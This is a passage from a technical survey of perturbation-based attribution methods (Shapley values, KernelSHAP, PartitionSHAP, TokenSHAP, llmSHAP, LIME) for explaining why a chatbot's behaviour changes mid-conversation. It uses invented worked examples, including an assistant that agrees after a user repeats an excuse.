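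That result is unlikely to carry over to changes of behaviour. Analysts want to explain the content of a summary, so similarity of content is a reasonable measure there. But similarity to the original can stay high when the behaviour reverses. "I can write that letter for you" and "I can't write that letter for you" differ by one short word, and an embedding model may place them close together. Similarity may also fall when the model still agrees but does so in two lines instead of twenty, or in French. The test for logical implication is a better choice here, since a refusal doesn't imply an agreement.

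Similarity also varies by chance from one reply to the next, which *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* handles with a method called distribution-based sensitivity analysis. It swaps a token for one of its nearest neighbours in an embedding space, samples many replies to the original and to the altered prompt, and turns all of them into vectors. It then compares the two sets by their energy distance:

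energy distance = 2 × (average distance between an original and an altered reply) − (average distance among original replies) − (average distance among altered replies)

The value is near zero if the swap made no difference. The method also computes a p-value, and averages both numbers over the neighbours and over repeated occurrences of the word. In one example, the model's replies to a request for legal advice depend on the person's name, which should be irrelevant.

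This method needs no behaviour score chosen in advance, so it suits a first look at an unfamiliar prompt. However, it does not distinguish between kinds of change, so a word that makes the reply more formal can score as highly as one that makes the model agree. In a window of 100 tokens, about five will pass p < 0.05 by chance alone, and averaging several p-values does not give a valid p-value. A word's nearest neighbour is often a synonym or its own plural, so a word can have a strong effect on the behaviour and still score near zero.

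### Probabilities or log-odds

Leave-one-out ranks the units in the same order on the probability and log-odds scales, because it compares every altered text with the same full text and log-odds always rise when probability rises. SHAP and LIME combine measurements from many partial texts with different starting points, so the scale can change the order. In an invented example, an analyst measures how much two sentences add to the chance of agreement in two partial texts, one where agreement is very unlikely and one where it is possible.

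| Sentence and scale | Agreement very unlikely | Agreement possible | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, log-odds | −5 to −3 | −1 to −0.5 | 1.25 |
| B, log-odds | −5 to −5 | −1 to 0.5 | 0.75 |
| A, probability | 0.007 to 0.047 | 0.27 to 0.38 | 0.07 |
| B, probability | 0.007 to 0.007 | 0.27 to 0.62 | 0.18 |

A ranks first in log-odds because it multiplies the odds by about seven when the model would otherwise almost certainly refuse, while B ranks first in probability because it changes more actual replies. Both rankings are correct, but log-odds are usually better for explaining a sudden change, since they still show the effect of text that moved the model towards the change without causing it. SHAP's *Using custom functions and tokenizers* also converts a classifier's probabilities to log-odds before attribution. Probabilities are better for judging practical effect.

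Log-odds estimated by sampling are unreliable at the extremes. If none of 50 replies agrees, the estimate is minus infinity. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the counts of agreeing and non-agreeing replies, which gives ln(0.5 / 50.5) = −4.6. If none of 500 agrees, the same fix gives −6.9. These extreme estimates depend mostly on the number of replies sampled, so every coalition needs the same number of samples, and small differences between extreme values mean little.

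### Making the score measure the change

The scores add up to the change only if removing the whole window brings back the earlier behaviour. The analyst should measure this first.

In the landlord case, deleting the added text takes the log-odds of agreement from +3 back to −3. Replacing it with a row of blank symbols may only bring the log-odds down to −1, so the scores add up to 4 instead of 6. The missing 2 is the effect of a blank message compared with no message, and it isn't assigned to any unit in the window. This gap would be too large for sampling error, because with 200 replies an estimate near −3 has a standard error of about 0.3. For a window in the middle of a reply, even deletion may not return the log-odds to their earlier value, since the remaining text may be something the model never wrote.

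Comparing one attribution from before the change with one from after it is not a substitute for this step, as an example in the SHAP library's documentation shows. *Custom text generation and debugging biased outputs* measures how strongly the sentence "I know many people who are Russian." makes an older model, GPT-2, continue with "They love their vodka!" For the token "vodka", the log-odds are −9.30 with the whole input masked and −6.92 with the full sentence, which raises the probability from about 1 in 11,000 to 1 in 1,000. The word "Russian" scores 2.65. When "Greek" replaces "Russian", the log-odds with the full sentence are −9.94 and "Greek" scores 0.16.

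The two sentences differ in one word, so that word must account for the whole gap of 3.02. Subtracting one explanation from the other assigns it only 2.49. The remaining 0.54 or so goes to words that both sentences share, mostly "are" and "many". This happens because both explanations start from a masked sentence, and the effect of "are" depends on which nationality follows it. A single attribution that starts from the "Greek" sentence and replaces one word gives that word the full 3.02.

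Ciaperoni and colleagues argue more broadly for explaining a shift directly. After they trained models on bad medical advice, the models recommended urgent care less often. Attribution on one retrained model alone highlighted the word "headache" in a prompt. When they subtracted the original model's scores, "mild" had the largest increase. They consider such subtraction informative but only correlational, and then test the models' internal activations.

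Ciaperoni and colleagues study changes in the model's weights, whereas in a conversation only the text changes. The requirement that an explanation of a shift include the earlier state as its reference still applies, and it is easier to meet in a conversation because the text added since the earlier state is known exactly. They remark that a method for in-context changes can attribute them directly to the tokens introduced in the prompt. One way to do this is to find a window of tokens whose removal restores the earlier behaviour.

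### What the model reads in place of a removed unit

An autoregressive model's training included no symbol that means "absent", so removing a token means giving the model a different sequence. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that the usual substitutes, such as zero vectors, random tokens and arbitrary masks, are unlike anything in the training data. The measured effect then reflects the model's response to strange input as well as the removed token's contribution. They consider an attribution valid only if training has covered the altered inputs, and they meet this condition with a new model, Steerling-8B, which is trained to fill in masked tokens. An analyst explaining an existing chatbot can't retrain it and has to choose the substitute that distorts the result least.

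Suppose the analyst wants to score the word "placeholder" in these sentences from the landlord conversation: "It's only a placeholder. She will replace it with her own." The log-odds are invented.

| Rule | What the model reads | Log-odds of agreeing | Score of "placeholder" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | It's only a placeholder. She will replace it with her own. | 3.0 | |
| Deletion | It's only a. She will replace it with her own. | 1.5 | 1.5 |
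| Masking | It's only a …. She will replace it with her own. | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Replacement | It's only a letter. She will replace it with her own. | −0.5 | 3.5 |

Deletion leaves an ungrammatical sentence, so its score combines the effect of losing the excuse with the effect of the error. Masking leaves a gap, but the next sentence supplies most of the missing meaning, and the model still responds as if the user had offered the excuse. Replacement keeps the sentence grammatical, but its score measures the difference between "letter" and "placeholder", and a different substitute would have given a different score. Because the three rules measure different things, an attribution is hard to interpret if the reader doesn't know which rule produced it.

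Software often chooses what replaces removed tokens without telling the user. SHAP uses the tokenizer's own mask symbol, or "…" if there isn't one. It can also collapse a run of masked tokens into a single symbol, so a missing word and a missing paragraph may look the same in the model's input. Captum uses token 0 by default because it commonly stands for an unknown token, but in GPT-2's vocabulary token 0 is an exclamation mark.

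Researchers disagree about how much harm masking does. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) says that replacing removed tokens with a padding symbol is common practice for text classifiers. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses a mask symbol with large language models and claims that this removes a word's meaning without creating unfamiliar input. The claim is plausible for models trained to fill in masks but doubtful for autoregressive models.

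*OmniTrace* (2026) shows how much damage removing tokens can do. When it replaced every token of a random passage with the same average embedding (the vector that represents a token inside the model), the log-probability fell by 1.70 per token of output, whichever passage it hid. Using blank tokens instead lowered it by only 0.03. A fall of 1.70 cuts a token's probability to about 18% of its former value. Any removal rule can be tested the same way, by hiding a passage that can't matter. If the score moves about as much as it does for the passages under study, the change reflects damage from the removal itself.

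Analysts with access to the model's internals can also block attention to a token instead of editing the text. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) does this with a weight between 0 and 1 that reduces the token's influence in every attention head of every layer. All other tokens keep their positions, and the input contains no unusual symbol that could affect the model's output. However, gaps in the middle of the attention pattern rarely or never occurred in training.

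### Plausible alternatives

Miglani and colleagues recommend replacements that keep the text natural. In their example, "Sarah" replaces "Dave", "Seattle" replaces "Palm Coast" and "doctor" replaces "lawyer". They suggest treating words that must change together as one unit, such as a city and its state or "Dave" and "His", because replacing only the city produces "Seattle, FL", a place that doesn't exist. Captum can also draw replacements from a list, such as common first names, so the result doesn't depend on one arbitrary choice.

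Averaging over all possible replacements removes the choice altogether. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, define the score of the token at position i as

score = ln [ P(reply | prompt) / Σ P(reply | prompt with w at position i) × P(w | rest of the prompt) ], summed over every token w in the vocabulary.

The last factor depends on the text on both sides of the gap, but a language model predicts only from left to right. By Bayes' rule, P(w | rest) is proportional to P(w | text before) × P(text after | text before, w), and the model can compute both probabilities in this product.

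The same idea works with the probability of agreement in place of the probability of a reply. Suppose the words that fit "It's only a ___. She will replace it with her own" are "draft" (0.6), "placeholder" (0.3) and "letter" (0.1), and that the assistant agrees with probability 0.95, 0.95 and 0.38 respectively. The average is 0.89, or log-odds of about 2.1, so "placeholder" scores only 0.9. The score is low because "draft", the most likely word, works equally well as an excuse.

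A score near zero can therefore mean that the token didn't matter, or that the surrounding text already implied it. Shilpika and colleagues found that tokens with scores near zero were mostly easy to guess from the rest of the prompt. This is a serious limitation when looking for the cause of a change, because the decisive idea may appear in several places. Scoring whole sentences helps, but this formula scores one token at a time.

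A negative score means that other tokens would have made the reply more likely. In a prompt that began with the label "Passage", the second half of that word had a negative score in a small Llama model, whose reply was muddled. The method indicated that "Sentence" would suit the model better, and the reply became more coherent when the researchers made that change. This helps find wording that the model handles badly, but it explains how well the wording suits the model more than how it influences a behaviour.

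Each token requires a run for every entry in the vocabulary, so a window of 30 tokens and a vocabulary of 200,000 would take 6 million runs. Shilpika and colleagues used models of at most about 1.7 billion parameters, and suggest restricting the sum to the most probable tokens to reduce the computation.

### Bounded noise

*Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) adds random noise to token embeddings instead of removing tokens. For each token, it searches for the largest amount of noise that leaves the model's predicted next token unchanged. It then adds the smallest of these amounts to each token in turn. A token's score is the resulting fall in the probability of the original prediction, averaged over ten noise vectors.

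Noiser adds a little noise to token embeddings, which keeps the altered input close to text that the model handles normally. In the paper's tests, it was more faithful than SHAP and LIME, though the measures also altered embeddings, by blanking out parts of them. It needs access to the model's embeddings, and it suits sudden changes poorly because the noise stays below the level at which the prediction flips. The analyst therefore never observes the earlier behaviour and can't check that the scores add up to the change. A token that is sensitive to this noise is a candidate cause, and the analyst still has to remove it to see what happens without it.

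### Text that should stay in place

A chat model's context contains the text of the messages and special markers that show where each message starts and ends and who wrote it. If the analyst removes the marker at the end of a user's message, the model may continue that message instead of answering it. Any resulting change in the score comes from the broken format.

These tokens should stay fixed in every altered copy. Captum can exempt chosen tokens but exempts none by default. Its template option is safer because it keeps the surrounding text fixed and varies only the segments that the analyst names. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also let the analyst leave units out of the attribution, such as the label "Context:" in front of a document. Such labels can otherwise dominate the results. Shilpika and colleagues found high scores for the words "Sentence" and "Question" in prompts that used them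 as headings.

Removing whole messages also requires care. In the landlord case, removing only the assistant's second refusal leaves two user messages in a row, which some chat formats don't accept. Removing only the user's placeholder message leaves a conversation that ends with the assistant's refusal, so the model has no new user message to answer. SHAP needs a score for both coalitions.

One solution is to keep the refusal and the markers in place and replace the sentences of the user's message with neutral text, such as "Okay, thanks." That makes every coalition a normal conversation, but the version with every sentence replaced is no longer the one in which the assistant declined, so the analyst has to measure its log-odds separately. If they are close to −3, the scores still explain nearly all of the change. If they are much higher, part of the change came from the refusal or from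 the user writing again.

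## Shapley values computed over a window of tokens

Once every coalition has a score, the analyst can divide the change among the units of the window. A unit's effect depends on what else is in the text. In the landlord case, "She will replace it with her own" may change the assistant's response when it follows "It's only a placeholder" but have little effect without it. The Shapley value accounts for this by averaging a unit's effect over all the coalitions it could join.

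### The formula and its guarantees

For a window N with n units, the Shapley value of unit i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over all coalitions S that do not contain i.

Here v(S) is the behaviour score when the units in S are present, and |S| is the number of those units. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which the units of S come first and unit i comes next. The second is the effect of adding unit i to S. With three units there are six orders, so S has a weight of 1/3 when it is empty or contains both other units, and 1/6 when it contains only one of them.

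Shapley proved that no other formula has all four of these properties:

| Property | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Σ φᵢ = v(N) − v(∅) | The values add up to the difference between the full and the empty window |
| Symmetry | If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S without i and j, then φᵢ = φⱼ | Two units with the same effect in every coalition get the same value |
| Null player | If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then φᵢ = 0 | A unit that never changes the score gets zero |
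| Linearity | φᵢ(av + bw) = a φᵢ(v) + b φᵢ(w) | The values for a weighted sum of two scores are the same weighted sum of their values |

Shapley's original version sets v(∅) to zero, since a team without players earns nothing. *llmSHAP* points out that a language model responds even to an empty prompt, so v(∅) has to stay in the formula.

Under the null-player property, a unit that never changes the score gets a Shapley value of zero, but other units can get zero too. For example, a unit that raises the log-odds of agreement by 2 in half of the orders and lowers them by 2 in the other half gets zero, although it has a large effect in every order. Linearity saves work when the analyst tries several neutral replacements for a removed sentence, because averaging the Shapley values from each replacement gives the same result as attributing the average score. This doesn't hold if the analyst averages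 the probabilities and then converts the average to log-odds, because that conversion is not linear.

### The window as a game

In game theory, the units are players and v is the payoff a team earns. In the *window game*, only the units inside the window are players. For each coalition S, the analyst leaves everything outside the window unchanged, keeps the units in S, applies the removal rule to the other units in the window, and measures the score. By the efficiency property, the values add up to the size of the change if removing the window restores the earlier behaviour.

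Keeping the text outside the window in place affects the individual values as well as their sum. Suppose that the log-odds of agreeing are −6 whenever the original request for a letter is missing, −3 with the request alone, and +3 with both the request and the placeholder message. If the request and the message are both players, the request adds 3 when it comes first and 9 when it comes after the message, so its value is 6. The message adds 0 when it comes first and 6 when it comes second, so its value is 3. In the window game, the request always stays, so the message's value is 6, the full change from −3 to +3.

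The message's attribution therefore also includes the effect that it has only in combination with the request. This is appropriate for explaining the change, because the request was already present before the change.

### Equal scores, opposite remedies

Let A be the phrase "It's only a placeholder" and B the phrase "She will replace it with her own". The log-odds of agreeing are −3 with neither phrase and +3 with both. We consider two cases, which differ in the invented log-odds for one phrase on its own.

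| | Both phrases needed | Either phrase suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Score with neither | −3 | −3 |
| Score with A only | −3 | +3 |
| Score with B only | −3 | +3 |
| Score with both | +3 | +3 |
| Shapley values of A and B | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| Leave-one-out scores of A and B | 6 and 6 | 0 and 0 |

If both phrases are needed, A adds nothing when it comes first and 6 when it comes second. If either is enough, A adds 6 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second. The average is 3 in both cases, but a developer who wants the assistant to keep declining can neutralise either phrase in the first case and has to neutralise both in the second.

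A result in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) explains why the formula can't distinguish the two cases. The paper splits the score of each coalition S into two parts by comparing S with its complement, the units that S leaves out. The *odd* part is half the difference between the two scores, and the *even* part is half their sum. Shapley values depend only on the odd part. With two phrases, the only comparisons are between the full and empty windows, where the full window scores 6 more in both cases, and between A alone and B alone, which score the same as each other in both cases. The two cases therefore have the same odd part and differ only in the even part.

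The analyst can recover the missing information from the scores already measured. The interaction between the phrases is v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither). It is positive when the phrases work together (+6 when both are needed) and negative when they can replace each other (−6 when either suffices). Reporting leave-one-out scores next to the Shapley values also distinguishes the two cases. LIME usually gives different scores for them, because it gives more weight to copies close to the full text.

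The values also depend on how the analyst divides the text into units. Suppose the analyst splits A into two halves that work only together. If the change needs both A and B, it now needs three units, and each gets 2, so A's total rises from 3 to 4 and B's value falls to 2. If either phrase is enough, each half of A gets 1 and B gets 4. Splitting A therefore changes its share from a half to two thirds in the first case and to a third in the second, even though the model is the same. It is best to fix the units before looking at any scores, and to compare values only between analyses that use the same units.

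### Exact values and random orders

A window of n units has 2ⁿ coalitions, so 10 units have 1,024 and 20 have over a million. For 10 units, sampling 100 replies per coalition takes 102,400 replies, while the teacher-forced score takes 1,024 runs of the model. Storing and reusing each coalition's score keeps the total at 1,024 measurements, whereas applying the formula separately to each unit would take 10,240.

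For longer windows, the usual alternative is *permutation sampling*. Captum draws a random order of the units, which can be single tokens or groups of tokens, and adds them one at a time to the empty window. It records the change in the score at each step and averages each unit's changes over many orders.

The number of orders needed depends on how much a unit's effect varies with its position. When either phrase is enough, A contributes 6 if it comes before B and 0 if it comes after, so its contribution has a standard deviation of 3. An average over 100 random orders then has a standard error of 0.3. In a window of 10 units, 100 orders take up to 902 coalition scores, almost as many as exact enumeration, so random orders do little to reduce the computation in windows of up to about ten units. With 20 units, 100 orders take at most 1,902 scores, compared with more than a million for the exact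 values.

Running each order in reverse as well makes the estimate more precise. A comes before B in one of the two orders, so each pair of orders gives A an average of exactly 3, with no error from the random choice of order. In larger windows with more complicated interactions, pairing reduces this error but doesn't remove it.

An analyst can't use the efficiency property to detect a poor estimate, because the steps within one order always add up to the full change, provided that the analyst reuses stored scores. After a single order, A might have 6 and B might have 0. The sum is right, but the division between the phrases depends on which happened to come first. The analyst can still use the sum to check whether the software defined the empty window as intended.

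A better test is to compare the estimates with exact values on a case small enough to compute them. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does this for sudden events in simulations where several language models act as people in an economy or a market. With four agents and five time steps, there are 20 actions to attribute. In most settings, estimates from 1,000 random samples had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the exact values. Attributing a collective event to individual actions has the same form as tracing a change in a conversation to earlier messages. A high cosine similarity mainly shows that the large values are right, and small values can still have the wrong sign or order.

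### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced together with the SHAP framework, turns the calculation into a regression. It approximates the score of each coalition by a starting value plus one number for each unit present:

v(S) ≈ φ₀ + Σ φᵢ, summed over the units i in S.

It chooses the numbers that minimise the squared error over the coalitions, weighting a coalition of k units by

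(n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)],

where C(n, k) is the number of coalitions of that size. With 10 units, a coalition with one unit has a weight of 0.1 and a coalition with five has a weight of about 0.0014, which is 70 times less. Coalitions that are nearly empty or nearly full get the most weight because they come closest to isolating the effect of one unit. For the empty and the full window, the formula would give an infinite weight. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains, KernelSHAP treats them as fixed conditions instead, so φ₀ must equal v(∅) and the values must add up to the whole change.

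A 1988 theorem shows that the regression returns the exact Shapley values when it includes all coalitions. In the two-phrase example, when both phrases are needed, the starting value is −3 and the two numbers must add up to 6. Each phrase alone also scores −3, so without that condition the best fit to the single-phrase scores would be zero for each phrase. With it, the smallest squared error comes from 3 and 3. When either phrase suffices, the best fit to the single-phrase scores would be 6 and 6, and the condition again leads to 3 and 3.

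The errors of this fit distinguish the two cases without further model runs. With values of 3 and 3, the regression predicts a score of 0 for A alone. The measured score is −3 if both phrases are needed and +3 if either suffices. The gaps between predicted and measured scores are therefore worth checking, especially for coalitions that contain only one or two of the highest-scoring units.

In practice, KernelSHAP fits the regression to a sample of coalitions. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) uses it to measure the influence of 100 adjectives in prompts, where the adjectives form about 10³⁰ coalitions. Sampling each coalition together with its complement improves the estimate here too. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that this pairing separates the odd part of the score from the even part, and the even part does not affect the Shapley values. They also cite a proof that KernelSHAP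 with pairing gives exact values if no interaction involves more than two units.

The OddSHAP paper compares methods on eight problems with 14 to 101 units, using about 100 coalition scores per unit. LeverageSHAP, a refined version of KernelSHAP, was more accurate than permutation sampling on all eight. On a text problem with 14 units and DistilBERT, a small language model, permutation sampling's mean squared error was about eight times LeverageSHAP's. OddSHAP, which uses decision trees to find the strongest interactions and then fits only the odd part of the score, had the lowest error on the four problems with 60 or more units.

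The regression methods therefore seem better for windows too large to enumerate. However, in the benchmark each coalition has a fixed score, whereas a score based on sampled replies is uncertain. At 100 scores per unit, a 30-token window needs 3,000 coalition scores. If each score needs 100 replies, the total is 300,000, so analysts who rely on sampled replies usually have to merge tokens into larger units first.

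### PartitionSHAP and Local Shapley

PartitionSHAP, the SHAP library's default method for text, merges tokens automatically. It arranges neighbouring tokens in a hierarchy of clusters, divides the change between the largest clusters, and then splits clusters into smaller ones until it reaches the limit on model runs. Tokens in a cluster that it hasn't split get the same score. A band of equally coloured words may therefore mean only that the method reached the limit before splitting that cluster. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found no paper that describes the method and had to work out parts of it from the code.

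The clusters also mean that PartitionSHAP computes Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for players who belong to groups. While the members of one group are added one at a time, every other group is either completely present or completely absent. In the case where either phrase suffices, splitting A into two halves lowered its total from 3 to 2. If the two halves form a cluster, the Owen value of the cluster remains 3, and each half gets 1.5. This helps when the clusters match the phrases, but when a cluster boundary cuts through a phrase, the scores depend on where the boundary falls.

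Because Shapley values are linear, the analyst can add up the separate scores that the SHAP library gives for each token of the reply to get the attribution of the reply's total log-probability. To explain a change of behaviour, it is better to give the library a single behaviour score from the start.

Local Shapley reduces the number of scores needed by removing only units near the one under study and keeping the rest of the text. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) developed the method for text and image classifiers, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues adapted it to generated text. In their experiments, the neighbourhood reached two units to either side, and each altered copy lacked at most two neighbours in addition to the unit under study. Four neighbours give 11 coalitions (none removed, one of four, or two of four), each scored with and without the unit under study, so each unit needs at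 most 22 scores. A window of 20 units needs at most 440, and the total grows in proportion to the length of the window.

The formula averages the unit's effect over the coalitions of each size and adds the three averages. A unit that always adds 1 to the score therefore gets 3, so the values aren't on the scale of the original change. Dividing by three corrects the scale, but the values may still not add up to the change, because the method never empties the window.

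More importantly for changes of behaviour, Local Shapley can't detect redundancy between distant units. Suppose a user gives the same excuse at the beginning and end of a long message, and either one is enough to change the model's behaviour. With five sentences between them, every copy the method tests contains at least one of the excuses, so both score zero. The same happens if four neighbouring sentences make the same point, since the method never removes more than three at once. This is a serious weakness because people who press a chatbot over many turns repeat themselves a lot. A quick check is to remove all the suspected repetitions together.

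### Tools built for language models

*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) describes a tool that needs only the text of a model's replies. It makes copies of the prompt with each token removed in turn, adds a random sample of other partial copies, and collects the model's reply to each. The behaviour score is the similarity between each reply and the reply to the full prompt, based on the words they share. A token's importance is the average similarity for copies that contain it minus the average for copies that lack it. The tool then normalises the results, so they no longer add up to the change.

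The method doesn't add tokens one at a time in random orders, and in general its estimates don't converge to Shapley values. *Data Banzhaf* (2022), a paper on measuring the worth of training data, shows that the plain difference between two such averages estimates the Banzhaf value instead. The Banzhaf value gives every coalition the same weight, while the Shapley value gives every coalition size the same total weight. The two values are equal when there are two units but can differ widely when there are more.

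In an invented example, a ten-word phrase raises the log-odds by 6 only when it is complete, and an eleventh, unrelated word always adds 0.1. Each word in the phrase has a Shapley value of 0.6, six times that of the unrelated word. Its Banzhaf value is only about 0.012, because it has an effect only when the other nine are present, which is true of one coalition in 512. The Banzhaf calculation therefore ranks the unrelated word first. Sudden changes often depend on whole phrases, so this misranking is a real risk when the units are single tokens.

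TokenSHAP's *sampling ratio* is the share of possible copies that it tests. At a ratio of 0, it tests only the copies with one missing token and ranks tokens exactly as leave-one-out does. At this ratio, the scores add up to zero before normalisation, so a negative score means only that the token mattered less than average. In the tests by Horovicz and Goldshmidt, extra random copies at low ratios added noise without much benefit, and accuracy improved only from a ratio of about 0.4. For a 20-token prompt, a ratio of 0.4 requires the model to generate about 419,000 replies.

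TokenSHAP also tests whether random words inserted into prompts receive lower scores than the original words. The average gap was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 for a language model asked to rate the words, and 0.017 for random scores. Random scores should produce no gap, so the 0.017 indicates how much the measurement varies by chance, and TokenSHAP's margin over it is small. The test also assumes that an inserted word doesn't affect the reply, which may be false.

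*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen et al., 2025) builds on this tool with FeatureSHAP, which treats meaningful pieces of text as units. A language model divides a written task description into parts, and the software checks that the parts reproduce the original when joined. For code, a parser separates the function's declaration and its main statements. FeatureSHAP then deletes parts and measures how far the new output differs from the original. An input of 200 tokens may become eight parts, with only 256 coalitions. The same grouping suits a window before a change point, where sentences or clauses are natural units.

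The test of FeatureSHAP on irrelevant text improves on the one with random words. It inserted a nonsensical sentence, such as one about zebras navigating caves, and kept only the prompts for which the model's output stayed exactly the same. On average, FeatureSHAP gave the inserted sentences 0.010 to 0.049 of the total importance, depending on the model and task, compared with 0.161 to 0.194 for random scores.

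Part of this success follows from the design of the test. Removing the inserted sentence restores the original prompt, which is known to give the same output, so leave-one-out must score the sentence at about zero. Vitale and colleagues report a sampling ratio of 0, which in TokenSHAP means leave-one-out, but they also describe computing exact values and exclude prompts with more than 12 parts for that reason. If they used leave-one-out, the method could hardly fail the test. The test is more informative if they computed exact values, because the sentence could still have changed the output of partial prompts.

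In a harder version, the inserted part came from another prompt in the same dataset. GPT-5-mini, which estimated the scores from the prompt and output alone, gave these parts average shares of 0.014 to 0.031, while FeatureSHAP gave them 0.009 to 0.035. FeatureSHAP did significantly better in six of eight comparisons, mostly because it gave exactly zero more often. The test shows that FeatureSHAP can give irrelevant text low scores, but not that it ranks the influential parts correctly. In a survey, 37 software engineers and researchers found the explanations meaningful, but they could judge only whether the highlighted parts looked plausible.

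*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) has a similar name to TokenSHAP but works quite differently. It aims to find the source of a particular word or number in a reply. The method stores every token of the context together with a vector that represents the text before it. To explain a token of the reply, it finds the stored entries whose preceding text is most similar and lets them vote on the next token. The payoff is 1 if the vote produces the reply's token and 0 otherwise. For a voting scheme like this, an algorithm can compute exact Shapley values in time that grows only with the square of the number of tokens.

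The values are exact for the vote, but the language model is never run on an altered context. Xiao and colleagues report that TokenShapley was 11–23% more accurate than earlier methods at finding supporting tokens in two of their tests. The method suits questions such as which line of a medical database a dosage came from. It is of little use when an assistant starts to agree, because the assistant isn't copying a token from the context.

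### Stored replies and sliding windows in llmSHAP

*llmSHAP* examines which of Shapley's guarantees still hold when a model's replies vary by chance, and compares four ways of computing the scores. The last column gives the approximate number of model replies needed for 10 units, with one reply per measurement and sliding windows of three units.

| Variant | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player | Replies for 10 units |
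|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley formula, new reply each time | No | Yes | Yes | 10,240 |
| Shapley formula, stored replies | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1,024 |
| Sliding window | No | No | Yes | 64 |
| Leave-one-out | No | Yes | Yes | 11 |

Efficiency depends on the scores of partial windows cancelling when the Shapley values are summed. In a window with units A and B, the score of A alone is added when computing A's value and subtracted when computing B's. If both calculations use the same stored score, the two terms cancel, and only the scores of the full and empty windows remain in the sum. If the model generates a new reply for each calculation, the two scores usually differ and leave a remainder in the sum.

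The "yes" entries for symmetry and the null player in the first row apply only to the measured scores. A unit gets zero if these scores are the same with and without it. But when each measurement uses new random replies, the scores are almost never exactly the same, so a unit with no influence will usually get a nonzero value.

Storing one reply per coalition restores all the guarantees, but *llmSHAP* warns that users may then think the model less variable than it is. Drawing several replies per coalition brings the scores closer to the model's average behaviour, but some remainder persists if the analyst draws new replies for each use. An analyst can combine the two approaches by sampling many replies for each coalition once and storing the log-odds computed from them. The guarantees then hold exactly, and the scores are reasonable estimates. In the landlord case, with only the two sentences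 of the user's message as units, this takes four coalitions at 200 replies each, or 800 replies.

The paper reports a small experiment in which prompts listed 4 to 10 symptoms of a hypothetical patient and asked GPT-4.1 mini for the likely disease. Each symptom was one unit, and the score was the similarity in meaning between the answer to a partial list and the answer to the full list. The experiment used the Shapley formula with new replies as the standard and measured how closely the other variants agreed with it. The version with stored replies agreed most consistently across different numbers of symptoms. Agreement fluctuated most for leave-one-out, and a sliding window of three symptoms was in between. Running time rose exponentially with the number of symptoms for the two full versions and roughly linearly for the others.

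The results match what the theory predicts, but the standard of comparison is a noisy estimate that, according to the paper's analysis, doesn't satisfy the efficiency axiom. Agreement with it shows how well a method that needs less computation reproduces one that needs more, but not whether either method identified the symptoms that mattered. The temperature was also low, at 0.2, so the replies varied less than they would in many chatbots.

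*llmSHAP* uses a sliding window, which is similar to the window game but not the same. It moves a short span of units along the text one step at a time. At each position, it computes Shapley values for the units inside the span while keeping all the others. A unit's final score is the average of its values over the spans that contain it.

The paper uses a game with units a, b, c and d to show that computing Shapley values over a window breaks two guarantees. The score is 1 for a and b together, 1 for b and c together, 2 for all four, and 0 for every other coalition. The printed results don't follow the paper's algorithm, because they were computed as if the units outside the window were absent.

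| Calculation, with spans of two units | a | b | c | d | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2 |
| Sliding window, outside units kept (the algorithm) | 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 3.25 |
| Sliding window, outside units absent (the printed figures) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1.25 |

The first span contains a and b, and c and d stay in place because units outside the span are kept. The score is then 2 if a and b are both present and 0 otherwise, so each gets 1. In the same way, b and c each get 1 in the middle span. In the last span, a and b stay in place and score 1 without c and d. Adding only c or only d lowers the score to 0, and then adding the other raises it to 2. Each therefore gets the average of −1 and 2, which is 1/2. Since c gets 1 in the middle span and 1/2 in the last, its average is 3/4.

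The paper's conclusion is correct on either reading. The scores don't sum to 2, so efficiency fails. Units a and c have the same effect in every coalition but get different scores, so symmetry fails too. The correction matters when testing code against the example, because a correct implementation of the algorithm won't reproduce the printed figures.

Efficiency fails because the scores in each span divide up a different quantity. In the first two spans they divide a rise from 0 to 2, and in the last a rise from 1 to 2. The scores add up correctly within any single span, but their averages across spans have no meaningful total. For a sudden change, the analyst should therefore compute all the values inside one fixed window. If the window has too many tokens for that, grouping them into larger units preserves efficiency, unlike using a sliding span.

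## LIME and other local surrogate models

KernelSHAP fits a linear model to the scores of many coalitions, with weights and conditions that make the coefficients equal the Shapley values. LIME fits the same kind of model but lets the analyst choose the weights. If the analyst gives the most weight to copies close to the original text, the coefficients describe how the behaviour responds to small edits, whereas Shapley values average over all coalitions, including nearly empty ones. But because the analyst chooses the settings, a LIME score means little to a reader who doesn't know them.

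### From altered copies to coefficients

LIME, as Ribeiro and colleagues describe it, starts by making altered copies of the text, each of which keeps a random number of randomly chosen units. Light and heavy deletions are therefore equally common. In a window of 20 units, the average copy lacks about half of them, and only about 15% of copies lack three or fewer.

For text, the original LIME method treats each distinct word as one unit, so removing a word removes every occurrence of it. If a user writes "letter" in two messages, one score covers both. An analyst who wants to know which message mattered should make each occurrence a separate unit.

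The analyst then scores every copy with the language model. Ribeiro and colleagues used the probability of a class as the score. Log-odds suit a linear model better, because a sum of weights can exceed 1 or fall below 0 and a probability can't.

Next, LIME gives each copy z a weight that falls with its distance D from the original:

π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²)

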